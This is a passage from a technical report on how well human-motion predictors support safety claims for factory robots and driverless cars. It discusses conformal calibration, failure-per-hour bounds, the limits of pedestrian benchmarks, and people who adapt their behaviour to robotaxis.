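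The checks also slow the forecast, which took a median of 66 milliseconds in total on a powerful desktop computer. The image check took more than half of that time. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 13 centimetres in 66 milliseconds. A stop function has to be designed around the longest delay, which can't be determined from a median. Thumm and colleagues list real-time guarantees as future work.

### From missed forecasts to failures per hour

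Thumm and colleagues compared their regions with a fixed-speed model, which starts from the same camera-based estimate of the worker's pose and expands it at 2 m/s. They also tried two variants of their own method. One uses the largest of the 130 thresholds throughout. The other skips calibration and uses the network's spreads directly, as if the errors followed a normal distribution.

| Region around the worker | Median volume | Joint positions missed, per million | Contacts in 265 billion placements | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
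|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, separate thresholds | 0.090 m³ | 160 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, largest threshold throughout | 0.413 m³ | 1 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fixed speed of 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 5 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned, no calibration | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main method's median region has a volume of 0.090 cubic metres, less than a seventh of the fixed-speed region's 0.686. The reduction in the robot's distance from a worker is proportionally smaller. Spheres of those volumes have radii of about 28 and 55 centimetres, so the learned region typically lets the arm work about 27 centimetres closer, which is still useful at a crowded bench.

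The miss rate of 1.6 in 10,000 is above the nominal 1 in 10,000, but the true rate varies enough between calibration sets that this alone is not a sign of a fault in the method. Without calibration, the bound is equivalent to one dangerous failure every 62 hours (last row of the table).

To get from missed positions to an hourly bound, Thumm and colleagues multiply three numbers.

The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, which makes 900,000 cycles an hour.

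The second number is the chance that a forecast fails, meaning that at least one of its 130 joint positions falls outside its region. This chance is much higher than the miss rate for a single position. Its upper limit is 0.0130, so the bound allows for 11,700 cycles an hour with a failed forecast.

Most failed forecasts are harmless because the arm is somewhere else. To estimate how many are not, Thumm and colleagues took the 436 failed forecasts from their test data and replayed them at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a simulated arm, which was moving parts from place to place. In 265 billion placements, the shield approved a movement that ended in contact four times. The observed rate is about 1.5 in 100 billion, but four events are few, and the upper limit at the confidence they chose is about 8.1 in 100 billion. The product is

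900,000 × 0.0130 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

A fifth contact would have raised the bound to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ and put it outside level d. But more placements are easy to simulate, and if contacts kept occurring at the same rate, they would bring the bound down towards 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The calculation is also cautious in one respect, because it counts every 4-millisecond cycle in which contact occurs, and a single accident can span several.

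The fixed-speed model has a lower failure bound than the main learned method. Thumm and colleagues report 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ for it, although their formula and other reported figures give about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The learned regions take up less space, but their failure bound is six to eight times as high, depending on which figure is used. The variant with the largest threshold has both a smaller median volume and fewer failures than the fixed-speed model. However, one in twenty of its regions exceeds 6.35 cubic metres, compared with 3.24 for the fixed-speed model, so the arm would sometimes stop for a worker who is well out of reach.

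### Many samples from few people

The recordings come from Human3.6M, a public collection of professional actors performing everyday scenes, such as discussions and phone calls, in a motion-capture laboratory. Thumm and colleagues trained the predictor on five people, used half of a sixth person's recordings for calibration, and tested on a seventh person.

A few people can supply many forecasts. Consecutive forecasts share 49 of their 50 frames, so a single reach across a table produces dozens of nearly identical cases. Thumm and colleagues estimate how strongly failures cluster in time and reduce the sample size accordingly before calculating the upper limit of 0.0130. This corrects for repeated recordings of the same movement but not of the same person.

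People differ in height, speed and habits, and one person's movements resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's. The calibration forecasts and a new worker's forecasts are therefore not exchangeable, even if the new worker does nothing unusual. Lee, Barber and Willett derive guarantees that assume only that the people are exchangeable with one another and that each person's own observations are exchangeable among themselves. Their method gives every calibration person the same total weight, however many recordings that person supplied. It reserves one further share for the new person, because that person's errors have not been observed and could be arbitrarily large.

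With one calibration person, the reserved share is half of the total weight, so the method cannot give a finite region for any miss rate below 50%, however many forecasts that person supplied. With K people, the lowest achievable rate is 1/(K + 1), so a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for a new worker would take at least 9,999 calibration people.

The method needs recordings of 9,999 people because it makes no assumption about how much people differ, and no robot maker will record that many for one product. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by also using some early observations of the new person. In a factory, each new worker could spend her first days beside an arm that follows the fixed-speed rule, while the system forecasts her movements and records how accurate the forecasts were. The system would use half of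 those observations to adjust its forecasts to her and the rest to help set the threshold.

Suppose 20 earlier workers supplied 1,000 forecasts each and the new worker has supplied 900. The lowest miss rate that Lee, Barber and Willett's method can support is 1 in 21. The method of Mallick and colleagues can support 1 in 110, which is better but still far above 1 in 10,000. This second method also assumes that each person's observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and overlapping video frames are not independent.

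A certifier who assumes that workers differ only moderately could accept a test on far fewer people, but would need evidence for that assumption, which testing one person can't provide. Suppose the forecasts fail ten times as often for one in ten workers, perhaps because they are left-handed or have a stiff knee. A test on one randomly chosen person has a 90% chance of missing these workers. The test needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

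A result in the April version of the paper suggests that such differences matter. Thumm and colleagues aimed for regions that would contain 99% of joint positions, but the regions contained 98.25%. They suggested that the test data included faster movements than the calibration data. The two datasets came from different people.

### What the 99.999% confidence covers

Thumm and colleagues state their hourly bound with 99.999% confidence. They split the permitted error of one in 100,000 about equally between two estimates, the chance that a forecast fails and the chance that a failed forecast ends in contact. If someone recalculated the bound many times, each time with new recordings of the same kind and new placements in the same simulated workplace, no more than about one bound in 100,000 should fall below the true rate.

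The figure therefore accounts for bad luck in sampling, but not for the possibility that the recordings or the simulated workplace differ from the place where the robot will work. A certifier who thinks there is even a 1% chance of an important difference cannot be more than about 99% confident in the bound, whatever the sampling statistics.

The simulated workplace differs from a real one in several ways that affect the result. In the simulation, people spend 2.3 minutes an hour in the arm's path, and the bound is only 5% below the limit for level d. If failures rise in proportion to that time, about seven more seconds an hour would bring the bound up to the limit. An integrator should measure the time people spend in the arm's path at each site.

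The simulation also places people independently of what the arm is doing. At a shared bench, the worker and the arm reach for the same parts, and the worker may well move unexpectedly just when the arm has dropped something. Failed forecasts would then cluster where they do the most harm. The 265 billion placements don't address this, because they replay the same 436 failures about 600 million times each, and many of the 436 probably come from neighbouring frames of the same movements. The placements measure very precisely how often those failures would lead to contact, but give no information about kinds of failure that the test person never produced.

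None of the actors was working beside a robot. *PrediFlow* (2025), which forecasts people's movements during shared disassembly work, criticises earlier research of this kind for neglecting the robot's influence on human motion. Its method refines an initial forecast using the observed motion of both the person and the robot.

Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because the fixed-speed model assumes that such movements do not occur. As a result, the test could not show the fixed-speed model failing because someone moved too fast, and its low failure bound does not reflect how often people exceed 2 m/s. The removal also helped the learned predictor, since these were probably the hardest movements to forecast. The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ therefore applies only while nobody moves faster than the standard's limit, and the safety case still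 depends on the old speed assumption as well as on the uncertain predictor.

The April version included the fast movements and used the lower limit of 1.6 m/s for every joint. About 2% of joint positions fell outside the fixed-speed regions, and Thumm and colleagues note that the speed assumption did not hold in their experiments. The actors were in a laboratory and had no reason to hurry, though hands and feet swing faster than a person walks.

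The system has only one channel, so it cannot on its own meet an architecture category that requires fault tolerance. Adding a second channel is harder here than in ordinary machinery. Two cameras feeding two copies of the same predictor protect against a broken camera, but both copies would miss the same lunge. A conventional scanner that applies the fixed speed would catch the lunge, but it would also stop the arm about as often as before, so there would be no reason to have the predictor.

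Thumm and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm. In every trial, the arm came to a complete stop before the operator could reach it, but they do not report the number of trials. The real arm used a single depth camera, whereas the test recordings came from two ordinary cameras, so the measured miss rate does not directly apply to the real arm.

On this evidence, a certifier could accept that the method keeps failures rare for one unfamiliar person moving at moderate speeds in a laboratory. Claiming level d on a factory floor would require test recordings of many workers doing the actual job beside the arm, with the fast movements left in.

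### Other ways to handle a wrong forecast

Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, let the forecast's uncertainty adjust the robot's speed and path continuously. A *control barrier function* measures how much room is left before the system becomes unsafe. Here it is based on h = d − d_min, where d is the distance between the robot's last segment and the worker's hand and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. A standard form of the rule permits only movements that satisfy

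rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With γ at 2 per second, the gap may close at 1 m/s when there are 50 centimetres to spare, but only at 0.2 m/s when there are 10. The robot slows smoothly as it gets near the limit. Busellato and colleagues add a small network that forecasts the position of the palm, and they widen the margin when the network is less certain.

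They report an improvement of about an order of magnitude over existing barrier controllers, with fewer and less serious intrusions into the protected space. For some tests, they had a second robot move an artificial hand so that every controller faced the same movements, but these tests don't measure how often real hands do something unexpected. The margin also depends on the network's estimate of its uncertainty. In Thumm and colleagues' experiment, a different network's estimates were far too optimistic until they were checked against real errors, so a certifier would want the same check here.

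Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues kept the crude speed limit and worked on making contact harmless. Their shield lets the arm enter the worker's reachable set if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough for the body part it might strike. The permitted energy depends on whether the arm could trap that body part against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. In one study they cite, serious skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to recoil than when it was trapped. The shield rules out trapping when the gap is wider than the body part or when the arm is moving away from the surface behind it. The arm can then move faster in open space than it could if the shield assumed that any contact might trap the worker.

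This design also assumes that the worker does not actively move into a painful contact, but it could limit the harm from a missed forecast. The arm could stop for anyone inside the small learned region and slow to a harmless speed for anyone inside the larger fixed-speed region. A worker who lunged out of the learned region would then meet a slow arm. The plant would lose some of the production that the predictor had gained, but the safety case would no longer require the predictor to be right 9,999 times in 10,000.

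## Benchmarks for pedestrian prediction and what they measure

Thumm and colleagues had to devise their own test of how often a wrong forecast would lead to contact. Researchers who forecast pedestrian movement for cars and delivery robots can use public benchmarks, which rank predictors by their average error. But a safety case depends on the chance that a forecast misses someone in a way that leads to harm, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence about that chance.

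### How the scoring works

Two old sets of recordings, ETH and UCY, still dominate the field. ETH has two scenes from Switzerland, and UCY has three from Cyprus. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) reports that they contain 1,950 pedestrians, filmed in places such as university campuses and walking zones. A predictor receives a person's position at eight moments, 0.4 seconds apart, and forecasts the next twelve positions, which cover 4.8 seconds. In *leave-one-scene-out* testing, engineers train the predictor on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every scene.

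*Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and true positions over the twelve steps. *Final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With p for a true position and p̂ for a forecast one,

ADE = (1/12) × Σ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|  and  FDE = |p̂₁₂ − p₁₂|

Benchmarks then average these errors over everyone in the test.

Take an invented case. A woman walks along the kerb at 1.25 m/s, or half a metre per step. Just as the forecast begins, she turns at a right angle into the road. If the predictor has her walking straight on, its error grows by 0.71 metres a step, which gives an FDE of 8.5 metres and an ADE of 4.6. Now put her among 99 people who keep walking along the pavement:

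| | ADE for the 99 | ADE for the woman who steps out | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.20 m | 4.60 m | 0.244 m |
| Predictor B | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.302 m |

Predictor A wins by almost a fifth, although a car that relied on it would not expect her in the road.

Many benchmarks also let a predictor make 20 forecasts per person and count only the one closest to what the person did. This *best-of-20* scoring allows for the fact that a person at a junction may turn left or right, and a single forecast can cover only one of those. But the scoring selects the closest forecast after the person has moved, while a car has to choose its speed before anyone knows which forecast is right. If 19 forecasts keep a pedestrian on the pavement and one sends her into the road, the predictor scores well whether or not she steps out.

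### Walking straight on

Schöller and colleagues compared neural predictors with a *constant-velocity model*, which repeats a pedestrian's last step twelve times. It needs no training and uses no information about the scene or the other people in it. For the best-of-20 comparison, they made 20 forecasts by turning the walking direction through random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees.

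| Predictor | Forecasts allowed | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED (neural) | 1 | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (neural) | 1 | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Constant velocity, random directions | 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN (neural) | 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
| SoPhie (neural) | 20 | 0.54 m | 1.15 m |

Adding random directions to the constant-velocity model cut its ADE by 28% without adding any information about the pedestrians, so best-of-20 scoring partly rewards spreading out the guesses.

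Schöller and colleagues then looked for the causes of the networks' errors. In the Hotel scene most people walk up and down the picture, while in the other four most walk across it, and the networks had learned the walking directions common in their training scenes. Training one simple network on relative movements in randomly rotated scenes reduced its ADE on Hotel from 1.59 metres to 0.30. Networks given only a person's latest movement did as well as those given the whole history. Even giving networks the true future positions of the twelve nearest neighbours did not reduce the average error, and the researchers concluded that interactions mostly have little influence on people's paths.

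That conclusion is about the average pedestrian. Most people in these recordings walk roughly straight for five seconds, so a model that assumes everyone does will score well, even though a safety case depends on the people who don't walk straight.

The newest networks now outperform the constant-velocity model on ETH and UCY, where it had previously led. In *TrajEvo*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) compared recent predictors on those benchmarks and then on drone recordings from Stanford that were not used to develop any of them. Their own predictor is a short program that a language model wrote and repeatedly revised. All figures are ADE with best-of-20 scoring, and those for Stanford come from versions developed without the Zara2 scene.

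| Predictor | ETH and UCY | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, random directions | 0.47 m | 16.3 pixels |
| EigenTrajectory (neural, 2023) | 0.21 m | 14.5 pixels |
| MoFlow (neural, 2025) | 0.20 m | 17.3 pixels |
| TrajEvo program | 0.35 m | 12.2 pixels |

On the ETH and UCY benchmark, EigenTrajectory and MoFlow both have less than half the error of the constant-velocity model. On the Stanford recordings, EigenTrajectory's lead over that model shrinks to 11%, and MoFlow does worse than it on ADE but still beats it on FDE. The program that came third on ETH and UCY comes first on the Stanford recordings. The constant-velocity model with random directions scores 0.47 metres here and 0.28 metres in the earlier study, on benchmarks with the same name. The two groups probably prepared the recordings differently, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

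### Other cities and other people

A predictor trained in one place often does worse in another. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained four predictors on a large dataset collected mostly in the United States and tested them on vehicles at German roundabouts. The most accurate, allowed six forecasts, had an average displacement error (ADE) of 3.06 metres, compared with 1.74 metres when the same model was trained on German data. Another had an error of 5.81 metres, compared with 2.02. Brief extra training on German recordings removed most of the added error, and for one model all of it, which would help a manufacturer that records traffic in every city before it starts operating there.

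Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tested predictors across datasets on a much larger scale. They trained a predictor on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They also trained a separate network to measure how different the datasets are. Forecasts were worse when the datasets differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The five scenes in ETH and UCY, the most familiar pedestrian benchmark, were very different from almost all the traffic datasets, so a predictor's success on them is poor evidence of how it will do at a road crossing. The 24 datasets come from eight countries, none of them in Africa, South America or South Asia.

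More varied training data can improve prediction. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports that adding drone recordings from Munich to a standard driving dataset improved prediction and planning by up to 44%. Variety also exposes models' weaknesses. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), which predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross, found that all the models compared scored substantially lower when trained on two datasets together than when trained on each separately. Some of that drop may be because the combined test left out the car's speed, which one of the datasets lacks.

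There is much less evidence on age. *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (2026) trained simple statistical models on the journeys of young residents, older residents or everyone, then compared the models' synthetic journeys with those of real older people. The model trained on older people matched them most closely on three measures, including how long they stayed in one place, with errors below 5%. But these models describe journeys across a city and cannot forecast where an older pedestrian will be in two seconds. Age probably matters at that scale too, because walking speed varies so much with it.

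### A few centimetres in the past track

In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) tested how much small changes to the input alter a forecast. They wrote a program that shifts each of one person's recorded past positions by at most 20 centimetres, searching for shifts that make the predictor forecast a collision, defined as two people's forecast positions coming within 20 centimetres of each other.

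Six neural predictors forecast collisions in 7% to 16% of cases before the shifts and in 59% to 90% afterwards, although the average shift was only 3 to 11 centimetres. Shifts designed to cause collisions in one network's forecasts often did so in the others' as well. An older rule-based model, in which simulated pedestrians repel one another, forecast collisions in at most 1.3% of these shifted cases, but it is less accurate on average.

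No pedestrians collided in the recordings. The experiment shows that the networks had not firmly learned that people avoid each other, so a car could brake for a collision that was never going to happen or expect a pedestrian to be in the wrong place. It does not show how often this would occur, because real pedestrians don't choose their steps to mislead a predictor. The experiment also tested random shifts averaging 20 centimetres, similar to the error the paper cites for locating people by camera. For one predictor, these shifts raised the share of forecast collisions from 7.3% to 17.6%. This smaller effect matters more for a safety case because sensors routinely make errors of this size.

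With shifts of up to 3 centimetres, retraining on the altered tracks cut the share of forecast collisions from 37.3% to 14.7%, while the ADE rose from 0.57 to 0.60 metres. A leaderboard that ranks by ADE would therefore place the original model higher, even though it is more vulnerable to these small shifts.

Current predictors can be fragile, at least when predicting vehicles. Schumann and colleagues altered past tracks at the German roundabouts and found that one model, ADAPT, held up fairly well. Its error rose from 1.74 to 2.32 metres under the largest changes. The error of another model, AutoBot, rose from 1.65 to about 14.5 metres. AutoBot's error was almost the same for changes of up to 25 centimetres as for changes of up to a metre, and it hardly depended on which model the changes were designed to target. Some processing step common to all the altered tracks may therefore have caused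 much of the increase. This would still be a concern in practice, because real tracks also go through processing steps.

### When the car acts on the forecast

All these results come from *open-loop* testing, which scores forecasts against recordings. In *closed-loop* testing, the machine acts on its forecasts, and real or simulated people around it respond.

If a recording shows a man waiting at a kerb because an approaching car kept going, a predictor that expected him to cross gets a bad score. But if the car had been using that predictor, it would have slowed down, and he would have seen the gap and crossed, as predicted. A predictor that expected him to wait would also have been right, because the car would have kept going.

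In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by testing eight predictors in a simulated car among simulated pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The predictors ranged from one that assumes constant velocity to large neural networks. In each experiment, they tested each predictor in 50 scenarios with either a simple or a more capable *planner*, the software that turns forecasts into driving decisions. They scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness, weighted equally.

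The researchers found no significant correlation between ADE on recordings and driving performance. With the more capable planner, predictors with larger errors tended to produce better driving, though the researchers drew no conclusion from this. When they measured each predictor's error during its own drives, the correlation was strong. They estimated that the difference between recorded and live traffic accounted for 77% of the mismatch with the simple planner and 70% with the capable one. The predictors had learned from recordings made in the same simulator, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain the result.

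Computing time also affected which predictor did best. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-velocity predictor led to the best driving. It takes about a millisecond per forecast, whereas two of the larger networks take 24 milliseconds. When the simulator ran more slowly to give every predictor more time, a neural network led to better driving than constant velocity did.

Eight predictors is a small sample for estimating a correlation, and a driving score that gives safety only a third of the weight can reward faster driving. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, and a certifier should not assume that a predictor with a lower average displacement error (ADE) makes a car safer.

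It is unclear whether the result holds for the newest networks, because most comparisons still use recordings. Zhao and colleagues list performance in navigation and planning as future work, but they report that neural predictors take 12 to 29 milliseconds to run on a graphics processor and 248 to 375 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A car at 50 km/h travels up to 40 centimetres in the first case and up to 5.2 metres in the second.

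### Simulated pedestrians

Closed-loop tests in simulation need simulated people, who are themselves models of human behavior. Tran and colleagues acknowledge a gap between how road users respond in their simulator and how real ones do. Developers increasingly train simulated road users on recorded traffic, often the same kind they use to train predictors. If nobody in those recordings runs back for a dropped phone, the predictor won't predict it and the simulated pedestrians won't do it, so the test won't reveal the error.

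Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has run a public contest in simulating road users since 2023, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants receive about one second of a recorded street scene and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring compares these versions with the recording on features including speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and distance to the edge of the road. Roughly, if a pedestrian's speed in 8 of the 32 versions falls in the same band as her recorded speed, that feature gets a likelihood of 0.25. A weighted average of these likelihoods gives a realism score between 0 and 1.

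This is a better test than ADE because it rewards a realistic spread of behaviour and penalises simulated people who walk through each other. But the recording shows only how people responded to the car that was there, and a closed-loop test of a new planner also requires knowing how they would have responded if the car had braked later or crept forward. The simulated people are also moving boxes, so they can't make eye contact with a driver or wave a car on.

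Rare behaviour has little effect on the score. Suppose that in one scene in a thousand a pedestrian does something dangerous that the simulator never produces. Because the contest averages over scenes, the simulator loses at most 0.001 of its score, even if the safety test is being run specifically for those scenes.

A certifier could ask the developer to compare how simulated pedestrians respond to the new car with how volunteers respond to it on a test track. Volunteers can't safely act out the worst cases, and they know they are in a test. Still, the comparison would show whether the simulator gets ordinary hesitation and yielding right.

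### What the standard benchmarks do well

ADE on ETH and UCY is still useful despite these limitations. Everyone can run the same test on the same data in an afternoon, without putting anyone at risk. Leave-one-scene-out testing checks, on a small scale, whether a predictor works in a new place, and Schöller and colleagues used this benchmark to expose the networks' weakness. The gains since then are also too large to be due to chance. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a clear and consistent improvement across generations of methods, with the best performing well in all five scenes.

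Researchers can also make benchmarks more like real driving. *Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds one from recordings of pedestrians in city traffic. Its predictor runs in real time and lowered ADE by 8.8% compared with the previous best, while using much less information. The team also installed it in working driving software.

Small differences in benchmark scores are unreliable. Schumann and colleagues trained each of their models nine times on different splits of one dataset and found that the ranking of two models could depend on the split. The top two entries on one Waymo leaderboard differed by only 0.01 metres, according to the review *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A developer can use a benchmark to rule out a predictor that does worse than a constant-velocity model, but a one-centimetre lead is no reason to prefer one predictor to another.

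### Scores closer to a safety claim

The simplest improvement is to count large misses, which an average can hide. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) forecast pedestrians' movements 2.4 seconds ahead at one junction in Aachen, Germany, and counted the forecasts whose ADE exceeded one metre. Training the network with a heavier penalty on large errors cut that count by 35%. Redesigning the network to use the time until a vehicle would reach the pedestrian and whether the pedestrian was in a crossing zone cut the remaining count by another 34%, but lowered the overall ADE by only 3%, from 0.190 to 0.184 metres.

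A count of misses can be used directly in a safety argument because it gives a frequency. Avineri and colleagues chose the one-metre limit themselves and do not present it as a safety standard. A developer would have to derive a limit from the car's braking distance and the width of the lane. Reporting misses by type of movement would also help. *SceneAware* (2025) sorts benchmark paths into straight, turning, highly variable and circling, and finds that overall scores are hard to interpret because the types are unevenly represented.

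A warning that a forecast is unreliable would also help, if it caught most of the bad forecasts. In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) tested such a warning on forecasts of body movement. The 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty had 1.79 times the average error. That makes the warning useful, but the other 90% of cases still contained about 82% of the total error.

Distance is a crude measure of danger. A forecast that is wrong by a metre along the pavement may not matter, but an error of half a metre across the kerb can be the difference between someone standing on the pavement and someone in front of the car. Some researchers therefore weight each error by how much it would change the car's plan. One method runs the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with what the person actually did, and measures how far the two plans differ. The resulting score is much more relevant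 to a safety case, but it depends on the planner, so a software update can make it out of date. This method also doesn't solve the problem of using recorded traffic. Tran and colleagues found that counting only the road users who might affect the car's plan improved the correlation with driving performance much less than measuring errors in live simulated traffic did.

The last measure is coverage by group, which is how often the forecast region contains the true position for each group, such as children, wheelchair users or people with walking frames. Overall coverage can be high even when a predictor fails completely for a small group. For example, if wheelchair users are 1% of the people at a crossing, a predictor can miss every one of them and still reach 99% coverage.

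Reporting each group separately takes far more data. By the 3/n rule, engineers need about 300 wheelchair users with no misses to support a claim of 99% coverage for them at 95% confidence. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, they would have to record about 30,000 people, roughly fifteen times as many as ETH and UCY contain. They would also have to know which group each person belonged to. A typical track stores a position, a speed, a direction and perhaps the label "pedestrian", which doesn't distinguish children from older adults.

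## People who change their behaviour because the machine is there

Most people in benchmark recordings had never encountered the machine that engineers later tested on their movements. After a driverless car has driven the same streets for a year, the people there know how it behaves and some act on that knowledge, so the recordings no longer match how people behave.

### The crossing game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because they would be hurt worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car removes that doubt about the driver, so in the paper's model the pedestrian yields to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving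 car (UC Santa Cruz, *Driving change*).

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assign numerical payoffs to a similar game between a cyclist and a vehicle at a zebra crossing. They chose the values themselves to rank the outcomes roughly. The table gives the cyclist's payoff first and the human driver's second, and leaves out the cyclist's option of getting off and walking.

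| | Driver goes | Driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist waits | 8, 15 | 6, 1 |
| Cyclist rides across | −500, −200 | 20, 7 |

Let q be the chance that the driver won't stop. Waiting is worth 8q + 6(1 − q) to the cyclist, and riding across is worth −500q + 20(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 14/522, or about 2.7%, so waiting is better if the cyclist thinks q is higher than that.

Michieli and Badia gave the self-driving car payoffs that make stopping its best choice whatever the cyclist does. The cyclist knows the car will stop, so riding across has a payoff of 20 and waiting only 3, and the cyclist always rides. In their simulations, collisions became rarer as the share of self-driving cars rose. They also modelled a fine for crossing out of turn, which made waiting the better choice again.

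The game assumes that the car can stop for a pedestrian. Millard-Ball states that sight distances and speeds must therefore leave enough room to brake. Bolder pedestrians are mainly a nuisance until they step out too close for the car to stop.

A car that travels at 50 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² would need 20.7 metres to stop. A pedestrian who steps out only when the car is at least three seconds away leaves it at least 41.7 metres. If she learns that the car always stops for her, and begins stepping out when it is only 1.5 seconds away, she leaves it 20.8 metres. If she stepped out when it was 1.4 seconds away, it would hit her at about 15 km/h.

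### What people do around robotaxis

Obstruction is the most visible form of adaptation on real streets. KQED reported on a woman stuck in a stalled Waymo taxi in San Francisco while two men stood in front of it and asked for her phone number. The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) describes four passengers who were harassed or felt threatened, one of whom said that "all the safety things then become unsafe if someone is following you". After an attack in January 2026, another passenger told The New York Times (*Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, 2026) that he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed its policy of not intervening. Standing still is a safe state for pedestrians, but it can trap a passenger with an attacker.

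Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to The New York Times, so a handful of cases can't show how often people obstruct its cars. Evidence about other drivers is also anecdotal. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers describe cautious robotaxis that let everyone go first, and one says other cars "dare to cut in front of it".

Real robotaxis don't always yield either, so a pedestrian who has seen one fail to stop has some reason to wait. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that failed to stop while he was crossing. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. The company has also made its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York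 Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, and WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes one creeping forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

### Experiments with pedestrians

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, built a small vehicle designed so that there is always some chance it won't yield to a pedestrian. As the two approach the same point, the vehicle repeatedly chooses at random between full and half speed. The probabilities come from a game-theoretic model in which both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer.

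Soni and Fox asked 27 people to cross in front of a vehicle 20 times each. The pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. The model fitted their behaviour best when the penalty for reaching the same spot as the vehicle was equal to a three-second delay, which is far too low for a real collision. However, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s, and a person on board could cut its power at any time. Soni and Fox suggest that people were trying to avoid the discomfort of a near miss as well as a collision.

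The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. That is one deliberate test of the safety system in every 180 crossings, within a single session. The sample is tiny and the setting artificial, but the result shows directly that people took risks because they knew about the safeguard.

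Other studies suggest the opposite. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) found participants more cautious around automated vehicles, and attributes this to unfamiliarity. In the survey in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians were also more cautious in every scenario but one. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites three experiments with cars that only appeared to drive themselves. In one, pedestrians felt less comfortable crossing than in front of ordinary cars, and in the other two they crossed much the same way.

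These results don't refute Millard-Ball, because most of the participants had little experience of driverless cars and his prediction concerns people who have learned what the cars do. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, which tested light signals on automated vehicles, checked for learning and found that crossing decisions were stable over several weeks. But a few weeks of laboratory sessions are weak evidence of how people would behave after a year of meeting the cars on the way to work. The best test would follow the same pedestrians before and after robotaxis arrive in their city and measure the gaps in traffic they accept.

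### Getting used to a robot at work

Factory workers who grow used to a robot may stand closer to it or move before it is ready. *Exploring human-robot cooperation with gamified user training* describes similar behaviour in a laboratory where people and a robot lifted a table together. One participant improved over the first nine attempts, then on the tenth lifted before the robot had finished gripping. Other participants also began to rush parts of the task. The participant who lifted early lost a few points in a game, but the same mistake with a heavy load could injure someone.

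How comfortable people feel around a robot is a poor guide to how much danger they are in. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) studied people getting used to a robot over repeated sessions. How much the person and the robot shared space significantly affected comfort. The robot's speed did not, even though speed strongly affects how badly a collision hurts.

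One proposed design would make the problem worse. *Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings* describes a system that sets a shorter safety distance for workers who trust the robot more. The robot still stops when a worker crosses that distance, but the separation formula does not include trust, and trusting workers may be the most likely to reach in early. Certifiers should ask for approach distances and hand speeds measured over months of real work, because comfort ratings and game scores cannot replace them.

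### How a better plan can spoil a forecast

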